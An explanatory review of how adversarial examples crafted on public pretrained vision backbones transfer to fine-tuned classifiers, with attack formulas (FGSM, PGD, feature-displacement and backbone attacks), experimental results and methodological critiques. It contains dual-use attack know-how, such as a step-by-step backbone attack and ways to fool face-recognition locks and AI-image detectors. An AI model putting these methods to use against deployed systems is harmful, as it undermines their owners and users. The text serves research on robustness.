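# Transfer of Adversarial Examples from Pretrained to Fine-Tuned Vision Models

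## What are pretrained models, fine-tuning and adversarial examples?

A pretrained model is a neural network that its developers have trained on a large general dataset and released for others to adapt. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular job by training it further, usually on far fewer examples. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would usually miss the change, but a network that classified the original correctly misclassifies the altered copy. When a company fine-tunes a public model to make its own classifier, an attacker can download the same public model. Images altered to fool the public model often fool the private classifiers built from it too.

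Pretraining takes so much data and computing that few developers can avoid starting from a shared pretrained model. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes public pretrained networks as the most common and efficient solution for researchers and engineers.

### Backbone and head

An image classifier has two parts, a backbone f and a head h. The backbone turns an image x into a list of numbers called features, usually several hundred or a few thousand. The head, often a single layer, turns the features into one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The whole classifier is written h(f(x)). If the head is linear, its scores are W f(x) + b, where W is a table of weights with one row per class and b holds one constant per class.

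Many pretrained vision models are trained on ImageNet, whose common version has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The head of such a model has 1,000 rows, one for each class. Someone who wants to tell apart a hundred kinds of flower replaces the head with one that has a hundred rows of random weights, then trains on labelled photographs of flowers. Telling flowers apart is then the downstream task. Some public models never had a classification head, because self-supervised methods trained their backbones without labels. One family of these methods pulls the features of similar images together and pushes those of dissimilar images apart, as Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*.

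The developer then chooses whether to keep training the backbone. Head-only tuning trains only the new head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) call this "linear probing" when the head is linear, in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. The resulting model is h′(f(x)), where f is the same backbone that anyone can download. Full fine-tuning continues to train all the weights and gives h′(f′(x)), where f′ is f after this further training.

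How far the backbone moves from its pretrained weights depends on the fine-tuning procedure. Kumar and colleagues show that full fine-tuning with a randomly initialised head distorts the pretrained features, because the lower layers change while the head is still learning. In their experiments, training the head first and then the whole network did better than plain full fine-tuning, by 1% on images like the training data and by 10% on images of a different kind. Developers also have some choice over which layers count as the head. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) describes variants in which the developer reinitialises some late layers of the backbone and treats them as part of the head.

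Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models, freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additions to them. Take one layer with a weight matrix θ₀ of k rows and d columns, and call its input u. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a Bayesian variant, the adapted layer computes

θ₀u + θ_B θ_A u

where θ_A has r rows and d columns, θ_B has k rows and r columns, and the rank r is much smaller than k or d. For a square matrix 768 wide and a rank of 8, that means 12,288 trainable numbers in place of 589,824. θ_B usually starts at zero, so before the first training step the adapted layer behaves exactly like the pretrained one. After training, the developer adds θ_B θ_A into θ₀ and has an ordinary network again, no slower than before.

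Low-rank adapters change the network's features even though the original weights stay frozen, because every layer with an adapter now computes a different function. An attacker who has only f faces the same kind of problem as with a fully fine-tuned network, because the backbone is now some f′ that the attacker does not have.

### Raising the loss within a budget

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights so that a quantity L, the loss, goes down. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y. A confident right answer gives a loss near zero and a confident wrong answer a large one. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels instead, so that the loss goes up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a maximisation over a set of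 permitted changes, which for the commonest set comes to:

maximise L(h(f(x + δ)), y) subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

Here δ is the perturbation, a list of the changes to each pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any single value may change. Papers give ε on different scales. Pixel values in ordinary image files run from 0 to 255, but many researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 16 in one paper is the same as 16/255 in another. Most of the experiments in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) use a budget of 16 or less, at which the change looks like slight noise if a viewer notices it at all.

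*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes can be enough. Consider a score that is a weighted sum of n pixel values, where the weights have average magnitude m. If each value is raised by ε where its weight is positive and lowered by ε where it is negative, every change increases the score, and the total increase is εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even a tiny ε can produce a large shift. Random noise of the same size shifts the score much less because its effects cancel on average.

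Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the sum to work. Not everyone accepts this as a complete explanation. Another explanation is that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) reviewed several such explanations in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* and called the question open.

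The linear argument leads straight to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(h(f(x)), y))

The gradient, ∇ₓ L, has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, so every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The result is the altered image, x′. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A network that had recognised a panda in the original image classified the altered image as a gibbon.

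One big step is crude, because the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss some distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(h(f(xᵢ)), y)) )

The attacker starts at x₀ = x, or at a random point within the budget. α is the size of one step, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the limit. The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss, so the loss itself increases. Kurakin and colleagues used an α of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, and their rule for the number of steps gave 20 at a budget of 16. In their tests on an ImageNet classifier, taking small steps lowered accuracy more than FGSM did at every budget below 48.

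Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD tends to get stuck at a loss well below the maximum. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. Neither method guarantees a wrong answer, because a higher loss only makes an error more likely.

### Targeted attacks and universal perturbations

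FGSM and PGD as written are untargeted. They push the image away from its correct class, and any wrong answer counts as success. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, many of them near neighbours, the result can be dull: Kurakin and colleagues mention one breed of sled dog turning into another. A targeted attack aims at a class t that the attacker picks. The attacker puts t in place of y and reverses the sign, so that the loss for t goes down. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the one-step version:

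x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(h(f(x)), t))

In papers on transfer, the "target model" is the model under attack, whether or not the attack is targeted. The "surrogate" or "source" model is the one on which the attacker computes the perturbation. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms this way.

Each perturbation described so far is computed for a single image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern v that fools a model on many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, require that the size of v stay under a limit and that adding v to a randomly drawn image change the predicted label with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a small tolerance rather than a perturbation. They computed such patterns from 10,000 training images and tested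 them on 50,000 other images. With no pixel value changing by more than 10 out of 255, the predicted label changed for 77.8% to 93.7% of the test images, depending on which of six networks they attacked.

Once the attacker has v, attacking each further image takes one addition. Lei and colleagues instead train a second network to produce a perturbation tailored to each image, so the heavy computation still happens only once, during training.

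### What the attacker can and cannot reach

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can run FGSM or PGD on it directly. In a query-based attack, the attacker can only submit images and use the model's answers to work out which changes help. This is slow, usually taking 1,000 to 100,000 queries for each adversarial image, according to Arakelyan and colleagues. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have …* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2021) notes that a service can also slow the attacker down by limiting how fast anyone may submit images.

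Research on pretrained models instead assumes that the attacker has downloaded the pretrained model and can compute any gradient through it, but has no access to the fine-tuned model, the data the developer trained it on or its list of classes. The attacker prepares the altered image on their own machine and submits it without testing it on the fine-tuned model first. They do need to know or guess which public model the developer started from.

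| Attack | Weights of the pretrained model | Weights of the fine-tuned model | Trial queries to the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | not needed | yes | not needed |
| Query-based | not needed | no | yes, often thousands |
| From the pretrained model alone | yes | no | no |

Papers define "grey-box" and "black-box" attacks differently. Arakelyan and colleagues use "grey-box" for every case in which the attacker knows the backbone but not everything else, so some of their attackers also know the downstream dataset or the tuning method. In *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), the attacker knows nothing about the fine-tuning but has the test images and may query the model. "Black-box" is used even more loosely. Some writers mean that the attacker can query the model, and others mean that the attacker has no access to it at all. These differences matter when comparing success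 rates, because knowing the downstream classes makes an attack much easier.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, raise the further possibility that the attacker publishes the pretrained model and then waits for others to build on it.

### The puzzle of differing labels

FGSM and PGD push an image away from or towards a class, which must be one of the classes of the model that the attacker holds. For example, snapdragons are not among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but an attacker can push a photograph of one towards "tennis ball", which is. Even if the public model then classifies the photograph as a tennis ball, there is no obvious reason why the flower classifier should stop classifying it as a snapdragon. The flower classifier's hundred rows of weights all correspond to flowers, and the attacker's formula contains none of them. A self-supervised backbone has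 no class scores, so the attacker has no classification loss to raise.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1,000-class model for low-resolution ImageNet into a ten-class model for STL10, a small set of photographs, and wanted to attack the fine-tuned model. They judged that the mismatch of labels ruled out using adversarial examples from the ImageNet model itself. Instead, they fine-tuned a second copy of the ImageNet model on CIFAR10, a dataset they treat as having the same ten classes as STL10, and computed the perturbations on that copy. This approach is sensible, but only an attacker who knows the downstream classes can use it.

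Inkawhich and colleagues attempted a harder case, a targeted attack between separately trained models with no classes in common. The attacker first submits ordinary images from their own model's classes to the victim model and records its predictions. If the victim model tends to classify ladybirds as "spider", then perturbing another image towards "ladybird" on the attacker's model may make the victim model classify it as "spider". This worked reliably for a variety of classes, though it requires some queries to the victim model. It worked better when the perturbation targeted features inside the network rather than the output scores.

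That last result suggests a way round the puzzle. A head receives features and nothing else. Call the change that a perturbation causes in them, f(x + δ) − f(x), the feature displacement. If the developer has trained a new linear head with weights W′ on the unchanged backbone, the perturbation shifts its scores by exactly

W′( f(x + δ) − f(x) )

and ImageNet's labels have dropped out of the calculation. The attacker can ignore classes altogether and work on the features. Arakelyan and colleagues push them as far as possible from where they were. Lei and colleagues pull them towards the features of a picture that the attacker has chosen, the "threat image". If the features match closely enough, the head gives both pictures the same answer, and the attacker need not know what the downstream task calls it.

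The attack may still fail, because W′ may give almost no weight to the direction in which the features moved, in which case the scores hardly change. The formula also holds only for head-only tuning. After full fine-tuning, or with low-rank adapters, the change in scores depends on f′(x + δ) − f′(x), which the attacker cannot compute without access to f′. Only experiments can show whether a perturbation that displaces the features of f also displaces those of f′.

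## Do adversarial examples made on a pretrained model still fool its fine-tuned versions?

Early experiments suggest that adversarial examples made on a pretrained model often fool its fine-tuned versions, although the rate depends heavily on how the attacker makes them and how much of the network the developer has retrained. A fall in accuracy on these images does not prove that the fine-tuned model inherited a weakness, because separately trained networks also share some weaknesses. Some classifiers also do badly on any altered image, even one with only random noise added.

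A convincing experiment needs two controls. One is an independent model, trained on the same task from its own random starting weights. If the perturbations lower its accuracy as much as they lower the fine-tuned model's, the effect can be explained without inheritance from the pretrained model. The other control is random noise of the same size, added to the same images and given to the fine-tuned model.

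### Measuring success

Suppose a fine-tuned classifier gets 90 of 100 clean images right, 85 with random noise added, and 45 with perturbations made on the pretrained model. Its error rate under attack is 55%, but that includes the 10 images it got wrong when they were clean. If those 10 stay wrong, the attack caused errors on 45 of the 90 images the classifier had gotten right, a success rate of 50%. By the same count, noise caused errors on 5 of the 90, or about 6%, so noise alone cannot explain the attack's success rate.

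The perturbations might still fool any network just as often. Suppose an independent model also classifies 90 of the clean images correctly, but only 70 of the perturbed ones. It has lost 20 of 90, or 22%, so only the gap between 22% and the fine-tuned model's 50% is evidence that the fine-tuned model inherited its vulnerability from the pretrained one.

Overall accuracies do not fully determine these success rates, because a perturbation can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. If the attack corrected all 10 of the images that the fine-tuned classifier first got wrong, only 35 of the 90 it first got right would still be right, and the success rate would be 61%. To calculate the exact rate, researchers have to record the results for each image.

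They also use different denominators. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, count only images that the target model classified correctly before the attack, as in the example above. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) instead defines a transfer rate over the examples that fooled the source model. Suppose both models classify the same 90 images correctly, and the attack fools the source on 60 of them and the target on 45 of those 60. The success rate is 50% by the first definition and 75% by the second.

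*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on adversarial examples, also includes a raw error rate that would be misleading without the clean error rate beside it. Examples made for one simple digit classifier produced 22.7% error on another, but the second classifier already got 21.2% of its undistorted training images wrong.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends trying more than 10,000 random draws of noise on each image and checking that they succeed less often than a white-box attack. That is a good check on a white-box attack, but an attacker who submits one image without testing it first gets only one attempt. It is therefore fairer to compare transfer with the average harm from a single draw.

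An experiment with iris recognition shows how much the noise control can matter. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) used perturbations made on the pretrained model to attack a classifier that identifies people by their irises. Nearly 100% of their untargeted attacks succeeded, even those aimed at layers where their attack failed on other tasks. They concluded that the iris classifier was so sensitive to noise that the perturbations worked simply as noise.

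### Independent networks also share weaknesses

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* also measures how well adversarial examples transfer between networks with no weights in common. The experiment split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into halves. Two networks of different sizes were trained on one half and a third network on the other. Each got about 2% of ordinary test images wrong. Perturbations just large enough to fool the first network on every test image raised the error of the second network, trained on the same half, to 26.2%, but raised the error of the third to only 5.9%. Gaussian noise of about the same size left the error of both below 3%.

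Increasing the average perturbation size from about 0.06 to 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, raised the errors to 98% and 43%. Noise of size 0.1 still left both networks with errors below 3%. A researcher therefore cannot take the independent-model rate from another paper, because in this one experiment it ranged from about 6% to 98% depending on the training data and perturbation size.

Targeted attacks have a much lower baseline. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), targeted examples made on one network rarely made another network predict the attacker's chosen class. The highest matching rate was 10%, even when the chosen class only had to be among the second network's top five predictions. Gaussian noise produced no successful targeted examples. A high targeted success rate on a fine-tuned model is therefore harder to attribute to noise,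 or to weaknesses common to all networks, than an equally high untargeted rate.

### Detectors with the same architecture

One of the first hints that related networks share more adversarial examples came from object detection, where a network draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and labels them. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) assigned a random wrong class to every object in an image and adjusted the pixels until the detector got nearly all of them wrong. They then tested the perturbed images on other detectors and scored each one by mean average precision, a measure out of 100 of how well it finds and labels objects.

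Two detectors had the same architecture, ZFNet, but different training sets. Perturbations made on the detector with the smaller training set cut the other's score from 61.07 to 22.15. Perturbations made on the detector with the larger training set cut the other's score from 58.70 to 13.14. The ZFNet perturbations only slightly lowered the score of a detector with a different architecture, VGG, from 69.14 to 66.01.

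The larger training set contained the smaller one, so shared data might have caused the transfer. Xie and colleagues checked this with two ZFNet detectors trained on sets that did not overlap. Adversarial examples made on each detector still lowered the other's score, from 56.03 to 25.40 in one case and from 58.70 to 30.41 in the other.

As a substitute for random noise, they also shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps every value but destroys the pattern. A ZFNet detector scored 3.61 against its own perturbations and 58.33 against shuffled versions of them, barely below its clean score. They repeated the test with transferred perturbations, adding one from a ZFNet detector to one from a VGG detector. The ZFNet detector with the larger training set scored 21.63 against the sum and 61.08 against the shuffled sum.

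Xie and colleagues attributed the transfer to shared architecture, but shared starting weights may account for part of it. They identify their detectors by architecture and training data, and do not compare detectors that started from the same weights with detectors that started from different ones. Detectors of that period usually began as ImageNet classifiers, so two ZFNet detectors probably shared starting weights as well as an architecture. If so, the experiment tested transfer between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, although it was not designed to.

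Another of their results fits either explanation. Perturbations made on a VGG network for segmentation (labelling every pixel) lowered the VGG detector's score from 68.88 to 56.33. Perturbations made on the ZFNet detector, which had the same task as the VGG detector, lowered that score only to 66.63.

To separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining, Mamede and colleagues trained 60 deepfake detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. They made perturbations on each detector with a budget of 8/255 and tested them on the other 59. They then compared pairs of detectors that matched on one property with pairs that did not, holding the other properties fixed.

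Architecture and pretraining both affected how often the adversarial examples transferred, and how much each mattered depended on the attack. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, sharing the exact architecture had the largest effect, raising the success rate by 22.34 percentage points. Under an attack designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise, sharing the kind of pretraining had the largest effect, raising the rate by 21.25 points, while sharing the training data raised it by 19.03 points.

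This is useful but indirect evidence that pretraining has an effect of its own. Two detectors with different architectures can both be pretrained on ImageNet without sharing any weights. Every source model was also a finished detector, whereas the attacker considered here has only the public pretrained model.

### First attacks from the public model

Wang and colleagues tested that attacker directly in 2018. They took a source image and a target image of another class, and altered the source until its features at a chosen layer of the pretrained network resembled those of the target. Lei and colleagues later used the same feature matching. The attack is sure to work if the match is perfect and the developer has left every layer up to that point unchanged. With a limited perturbation the match is only approximate, so the experiment measures how close it must be for the attack to work.

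The researchers tested four tasks, using the kind of fine-tuning that gave the best accuracy on each. For each task, they attacked 1,000 images that the fine-tuned model had classified correctly. They kept the perturbations so small that they could not see them by eye.

| Task | Part of the network retrained | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | last layer | 92.6% | 100% |
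| Irises | last layer | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | layers after the 10th of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | all layers | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The targeted results for faces and irises are strong evidence of transfer, because noise would almost never make a model predict a chosen person out of 65 or 1,000. The untargeted results are harder to interpret without an independent model for comparison. The table also does not isolate the effect of retraining more layers, since the tasks, the perturbation budgets and some of the pretrained models differ too.

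Wang and colleagues then made ordinary white-box adversarial examples on the pretrained model, aimed at its own classes, and gave them to the fine-tuned models. Fewer than 0.3% caused an error on any of the four tasks. They attribute this to the models having different heads, since such an attack pushes an image across a decision boundary of the pretrained model's head. The small size of the perturbations may also have contributed. Attacks of this kind are designed to find the smallest change that works, and in the MNIST experiment the smallest workable perturbations transferred poorly until they were enlarged.

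Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, dropped the target image, which an attacker may not have. They worked with VGG-Face, a public network trained to recognise 2,622 people. They kept its backbone fixed and trained a new head to recognise between 5 and 20 other people. The attack tries to make one of the backbone's 4,096 features enormous while holding the rest at zero. Call the enlarged feature zᵢ. Leaving out the constants, the difference between the head's scores for classes a and b is then

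(W′ₐᵢ − W′ᵦᵢ) zᵢ

where W′ₐᵢ and W′ᵦᵢ are the weights that the new head gives this feature for the two classes. Making zᵢ larger widens the gap in favour of whichever class has the larger weight. The attacker does not know which class that is, but someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock may not care whose face the system thinks it has seen.

Rezaei and Liu found that 87.82% of the crafted inputs made a classifier for five people more than 99% confident that it was looking at one of them. With 20 people, the figure was 79.16%. Photographs of strangers had the same effect 12.60% of the time. When Rezaei and Liu added a "none of these" class to the five-person classifier, the photographs of strangers never fooled it, but the crafted inputs still did 78.24% of the time.

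In the main experiments, Rezaei and Liu started from a blank image and put no limit on how far the pixels could change, so these inputs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The photographs of strangers are therefore a useful baseline, but they don't control for the effect of equally large random noise. The attack also depends on very large feature values. Rezaei and Liu aimed for 1,000, while the largest value they observed for an ordinary face was 47.22. When they aimed for 50 instead, the success rate fell to almost zero. The experiment still shows that a new head on an unchanged backbone offers little protection against an attacker who controls the features. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) later found in *Renofeation* that a version of the attack that limits pixel changes, though loosely, also fools fully fine-tuned models.

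### Zhang and colleagues' comparison

Neither Wang and colleagues' main experiment nor Rezaei and Liu's included an independently trained model for comparison. Zhang and colleagues focused on that comparison in their 2020 study. They attacked a model B with perturbations made on a model A, and varied how the two models were related. In the "scratch" arrangement, A and B started from separate random weights and learned from different datasets. In "fine-tune", B started from A's finished weights, so A was the pretrained model and B its fine-tuned version. In "common initialisation", A and B were both fine-tuned from a third model, C.

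| Dataset for A | Dataset for B | Training images for B | Dataset for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | USPS | 74 | SVHN |
| USPS | MNIST | 600 | SVHN |
| SVHN | MNIST | 600 | none |
| SVHN | SynDigits | 4,800 | MNIST |
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 4,500 | ImageNet32 |

The first four pairs contain images of the digits 0 to 9. MNIST and USPS are handwritten, while SVHN and SynDigits have coloured backgrounds. CIFAR10 and STL10 contain photographs, and Zhang and colleagues used the nine classes that the two sets share. The digit models had five layers, and the photograph models were much larger residual networks with 28 convolutional layers.

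A and B had the same classes in every pair, so the attacker could apply FGSM, the one-step attack, to A without having to deal with differing labels. This probably helps explain why ordinary adversarial examples worked so much better for Zhang and colleagues than for Wang and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues attacked each target model only on test images it had classified correctly, so errors it would have made anyway do not count. In the MNIST-to-USPS pair, at a budget of 0.125, the independently trained model stayed above 80% accuracy, while the sibling fell to 70.59% and the model fine-tuned from A fell to 17.53%. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the budget is about 16 on the 0-to-255 scale if they applied it to the rescaled pixels.

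The gap between 20% and 82% is large, and it appears in the setting that matters most, where the attacker has the pretrained model itself. Zhang and colleagues report no test with random noise. Noise seems an unlikely explanation because the independent model held up well against perturbations made in the same way, but only a test on the fine-tuned model would rule it out. A more serious concern is that the fine-tuned model in this pair was fine-tuned on just 74 images. It may have stayed very close to A, and a model fine-tuned on thousands of images could differ from A more.

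They mostly plot the results for the other pairs without giving numbers, and they give none for CIFAR10 and STL10. They describe the same general pattern, in which the accuracy of related models drops sharply as the budget grows while that of independent models stays fairly steady. They also found that transfer to an MNIST model was stronger from USPS, whose digits are also handwritten, than from SVHN. Repeating the SVHN-to-MNIST experiment with the larger residual network did not change the conclusion.

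### The measure gamma

Fine-tuning had a second effect, which complicated the comparison. It made models harder to fool with white-box FGSM. In the SVHN-to-MNIST pair, at a budget of 0.125, accuracy under white-box attack was 50.86% for the model trained from scratch and 84.96% for the fine-tuned one. Zhang and colleagues thought it might be unfair to compare the two models' accuracy under transferred attacks without allowing for this, so they proposed a relative measure:

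γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w

Here a_w is the model's accuracy under white-box attack and a_b is its accuracy under perturbations made on model A. A γ of zero means the transferred attack lowers accuracy as much as the white-box attack, and a larger γ means weaker transfer.

Dividing by a_w makes γ unreliable when a_w is small. If white-box accuracy is 20% and accuracy under transfer is 30%, γ is 0.5. If the two figures are 1% and 11%, the gap is still 10 points, but γ is 10. As a_w approaches zero, γ grows without limit, and at zero it is undefined. Strong attacks such as PGD often bring an undefended network's accuracy close to zero, so γ is least reliable when the white-box attack is working properly.

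Gamma can also mislead at ordinary accuracies. If the two models in the SVHN-to-MNIST pair kept their white-box figures but both scored 80% against transferred perturbations, the transferred attack would have harmed them equally. But γ would be about 0.57 for the model trained from scratch and −0.06 for the fine-tuned one, making the fine-tuned model look far more exposed to transfer. The difference would come entirely from the fine-tuned model's better resistance to white-box FGSM.

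Measured by γ, related models were usually easier to attack from A than independent ones. Zhang and colleagues mention one exception, the sibling models trained on SVHN and SynDigits from the same MNIST model, and suggest that plain handwritten digits were too unlike either dataset. Because of how γ behaves, the accuracies are better evidence where available. For MNIST to USPS, γ and the accuracies agree.

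In that same pair, γ for the fine-tuned model fell below zero at a budget of 0.125, so perturbations made on A did more damage than FGSM applied to the fine-tuned model itself. This mainly shows that a single FGSM step was a poor white-box attack on this model. Access to the target is still no disadvantage, because an attacker who has it could also have used A's perturbations.

A stronger attack would make the white-box figures more trustworthy, but its effect on transfer is hard to predict. Taking many steps raises the loss on A further, but it may also fit the perturbation more closely to details of A that fine-tuning changes. The images were also small, at 32 by 32 pixels, so the attacker had about a fiftieth as many pixel values to alter as in a typical ImageNet input. Larger tests followed, including about 20,000 comparisons by Arakelyan and colleagues.

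## Which choices in fine-tuning strengthen or weaken the transfer?

Retraining the backbone has the largest measured effect on transfer of any fine-tuning choice. Attacks made from the public model work best when the developer leaves the backbone unchanged. Most evidence indicates that full fine-tuning weakens them, although studies disagree about how much. The number of layers in the new head barely matters. Arakelyan and colleagues made the largest comparison of these choices, but several of their claims are stronger than their measurements support.

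### The 352 models

Arakelyan and colleagues collected 21 public backbones, all pretrained by self-supervised methods such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph or reordering the shuffled pieces of an image. Twelve were ResNet-50s, a common mid-sized network. The others were six AlexNets, an older network, plus a ResNet-101 and two small vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches.

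They fine-tuned each backbone on four datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) and Oxford Flowers (102 kinds of flower). On each dataset they used both head-only tuning and full fine-tuning, and tried each with a one-layer ("shallow") and a three-layer ("deep") new head. That makes 16 models per backbone and 336 in all. They also trained another 16 models from one backbone for a side experiment, which would account for the reported total of 352.

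The researchers attacked each model in turn, using adversarial examples made on the other models built from the same backbone, which they call proxies. A proxy that differs from the target only in head depth represents an attacker who does not know the depth, and likewise for the other fine-tuning choices. The attacks were targeted and untargeted versions of FGSM and PGD, plus PGD with four times as many steps. The sixteen models per backbone give 240 ordered pairs of proxy and target, or about 5,000 pairs over 21 backbones. The reported 20,000 comparisons therefore probably count several attacks on each pair.

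### The backbone attack

They also tried an attack that needs no proxy and no head. It looks for the perturbation that turns the backbone's features furthest from where they were:

maximise 1 − cos(f(x + δ), f(x)) subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two lists of features. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so the quantity to maximise runs from 0 to 2. The attack goes as follows:

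1. Run the clean image through the backbone and store its features, f(x), which stay fixed from here on.
2. Add random noise to the image, within the budget.
3. Run the altered image through the backbone and compute 1 minus the cosine similarity between its features and the stored ones.
4. Take one PGD step to raise this quantity, staying within the budget and the valid range of pixel values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.

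This is PGD with a different loss. The random start in step 2 is more important than in ordinary PGD because the cosine similarity at the clean image is 1, its maximum. The gradient there is zero, so the attack would have no direction to move in.

Cosine similarity does not depend on the magnitude of the feature vectors, so the loss would stay at zero if a perturbation doubled every feature. This is reasonable, because a linear head without bias terms would then double every score and pick the same class. But the attack also does not account for which directions in feature space the head uses, a weakness that later attacks address.

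### What the attacker gains from knowing the recipe

Arakelyan and colleagues ranked the choices by subtracting the success rate of PGD examples made on a proxy from the success rate of white-box PGD on each target. The gap grew most when the attacker did not know the target's tuning mode (head-only or full), second most when the attacker did not know the dataset, and least when the attacker did not know the depth of the head. They report the same pattern for targeted and untargeted attacks.

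The tuning mode comes first because a wrong guess can leave the attacker with the wrong backbone. A target with head-only tuning still contains the public backbone f, as does a proxy tuned the same way. A fully fine-tuned proxy contains a different backbone, f′, that the target does not share. An attacker who wrongly guesses full fine-tuning would therefore have done better to use the downloaded f unchanged.

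The proxy attacks worked far less well against fully fine-tuned targets, and matching the proxy more closely to the target made almost no difference. So the ranking must come mostly from the targets with head-only tuning. If a developer retrains the whole network, keeping the recipe secret seems to add little protection against proxies.

Attacks may succeed less often when the attacker doesn't know the dataset partly because the labels don't match. PGD on a proxy trained to recognise flowers needs a flower label even if the image shows a dog, and the paper does not explain which label the attacker uses. The backbone attack avoids this problem because it doesn't use labels.

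A later experiment also found that the head's depth matters little. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked detectors of AI-generated images. Developers typically build such detectors by freezing a large public backbone and training a small head to tell real images from fake ones. The attacker trains a substitute head on real and fake images and uses it to craft adversarial examples. Against a detector built on CLIP, a backbone trained to match images with captions, the attack succeeded on 98.1%, 100% and 99.0% of images when the detector's head had one, two and three layers, respectively.

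The attack's success depended much more on which data the attacker used to train the substitute head than on how much. When the attacker used a different dataset from the detector's, the success rate fell from 100% to 85%. It fell to 70% when the attacker also did not know how the developer had altered the training images (by cropping, blurring and so on). With only 100 real and 100 fake images from the right dataset, the attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time.

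### Weaker results on Pets and Flowers

Arakelyan and colleagues print a success rate for each backbone on each dataset. Averaging these over the 21 backbones gives:

| Target dataset | Average transfer success (%) | Range over backbones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.0 | 64.4–99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.6 | 47.7–89.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 47.3 | 44.1–50.1 |
| Oxford Flowers | 28.9 | 24.9–49.8 |

They find the low figures for Pets and Flowers surprising, since these datasets are much less varied than CIFAR-100, but do not explain them. The number of classes cannot be the reason, because Flowers has about as many as CIFAR-100. Errors on clean images may be part of the reason. The transfer success rate in this study is the share of all test images that the target gets wrong after the attack, including those it would have got wrong anyway. If the classifiers make more mistakes on clean CIFAR-100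 images than on clean Flowers images, those extra mistakes raise the CIFAR-100 figure.

Some of the entries look odd for this reason. The five backbones pretrained by colouring grey photographs score between 87.8% and 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and between 97.9% and 99.0% on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would be wrong 90% and 99% of the time. Either the attack reduced these classifiers almost to guessing, or they were already close to guessing on clean images. Neither explanation fits their Flowers results, which are about 25%, while random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time. Leaving out these five backbones does not change the order of the four datasets, which then average about 74%, 54%, 47% and 30%.

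### How close is the backbone attack to a white-box attack?

Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that the backbone attack is nearly as successful as a white-box attack, beats almost all proxy attacks and clearly outperforms a query-based attack, regardless of tuning mode, dataset or depth. These claims are the hardest in the paper to check because the comparisons appear only as plots and the paper does not state the perturbation budget. A reprint in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) adds no numbers.

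Counting clean errors inflates the success rates and makes the backbone attack look somewhat closer to the white-box attack than it is. The gap between two attacks on the same classifier is distorted less, because both rates include the clean errors, which mostly cancel. The ranking of mode, dataset and depth is therefore more reliable than the success rates.

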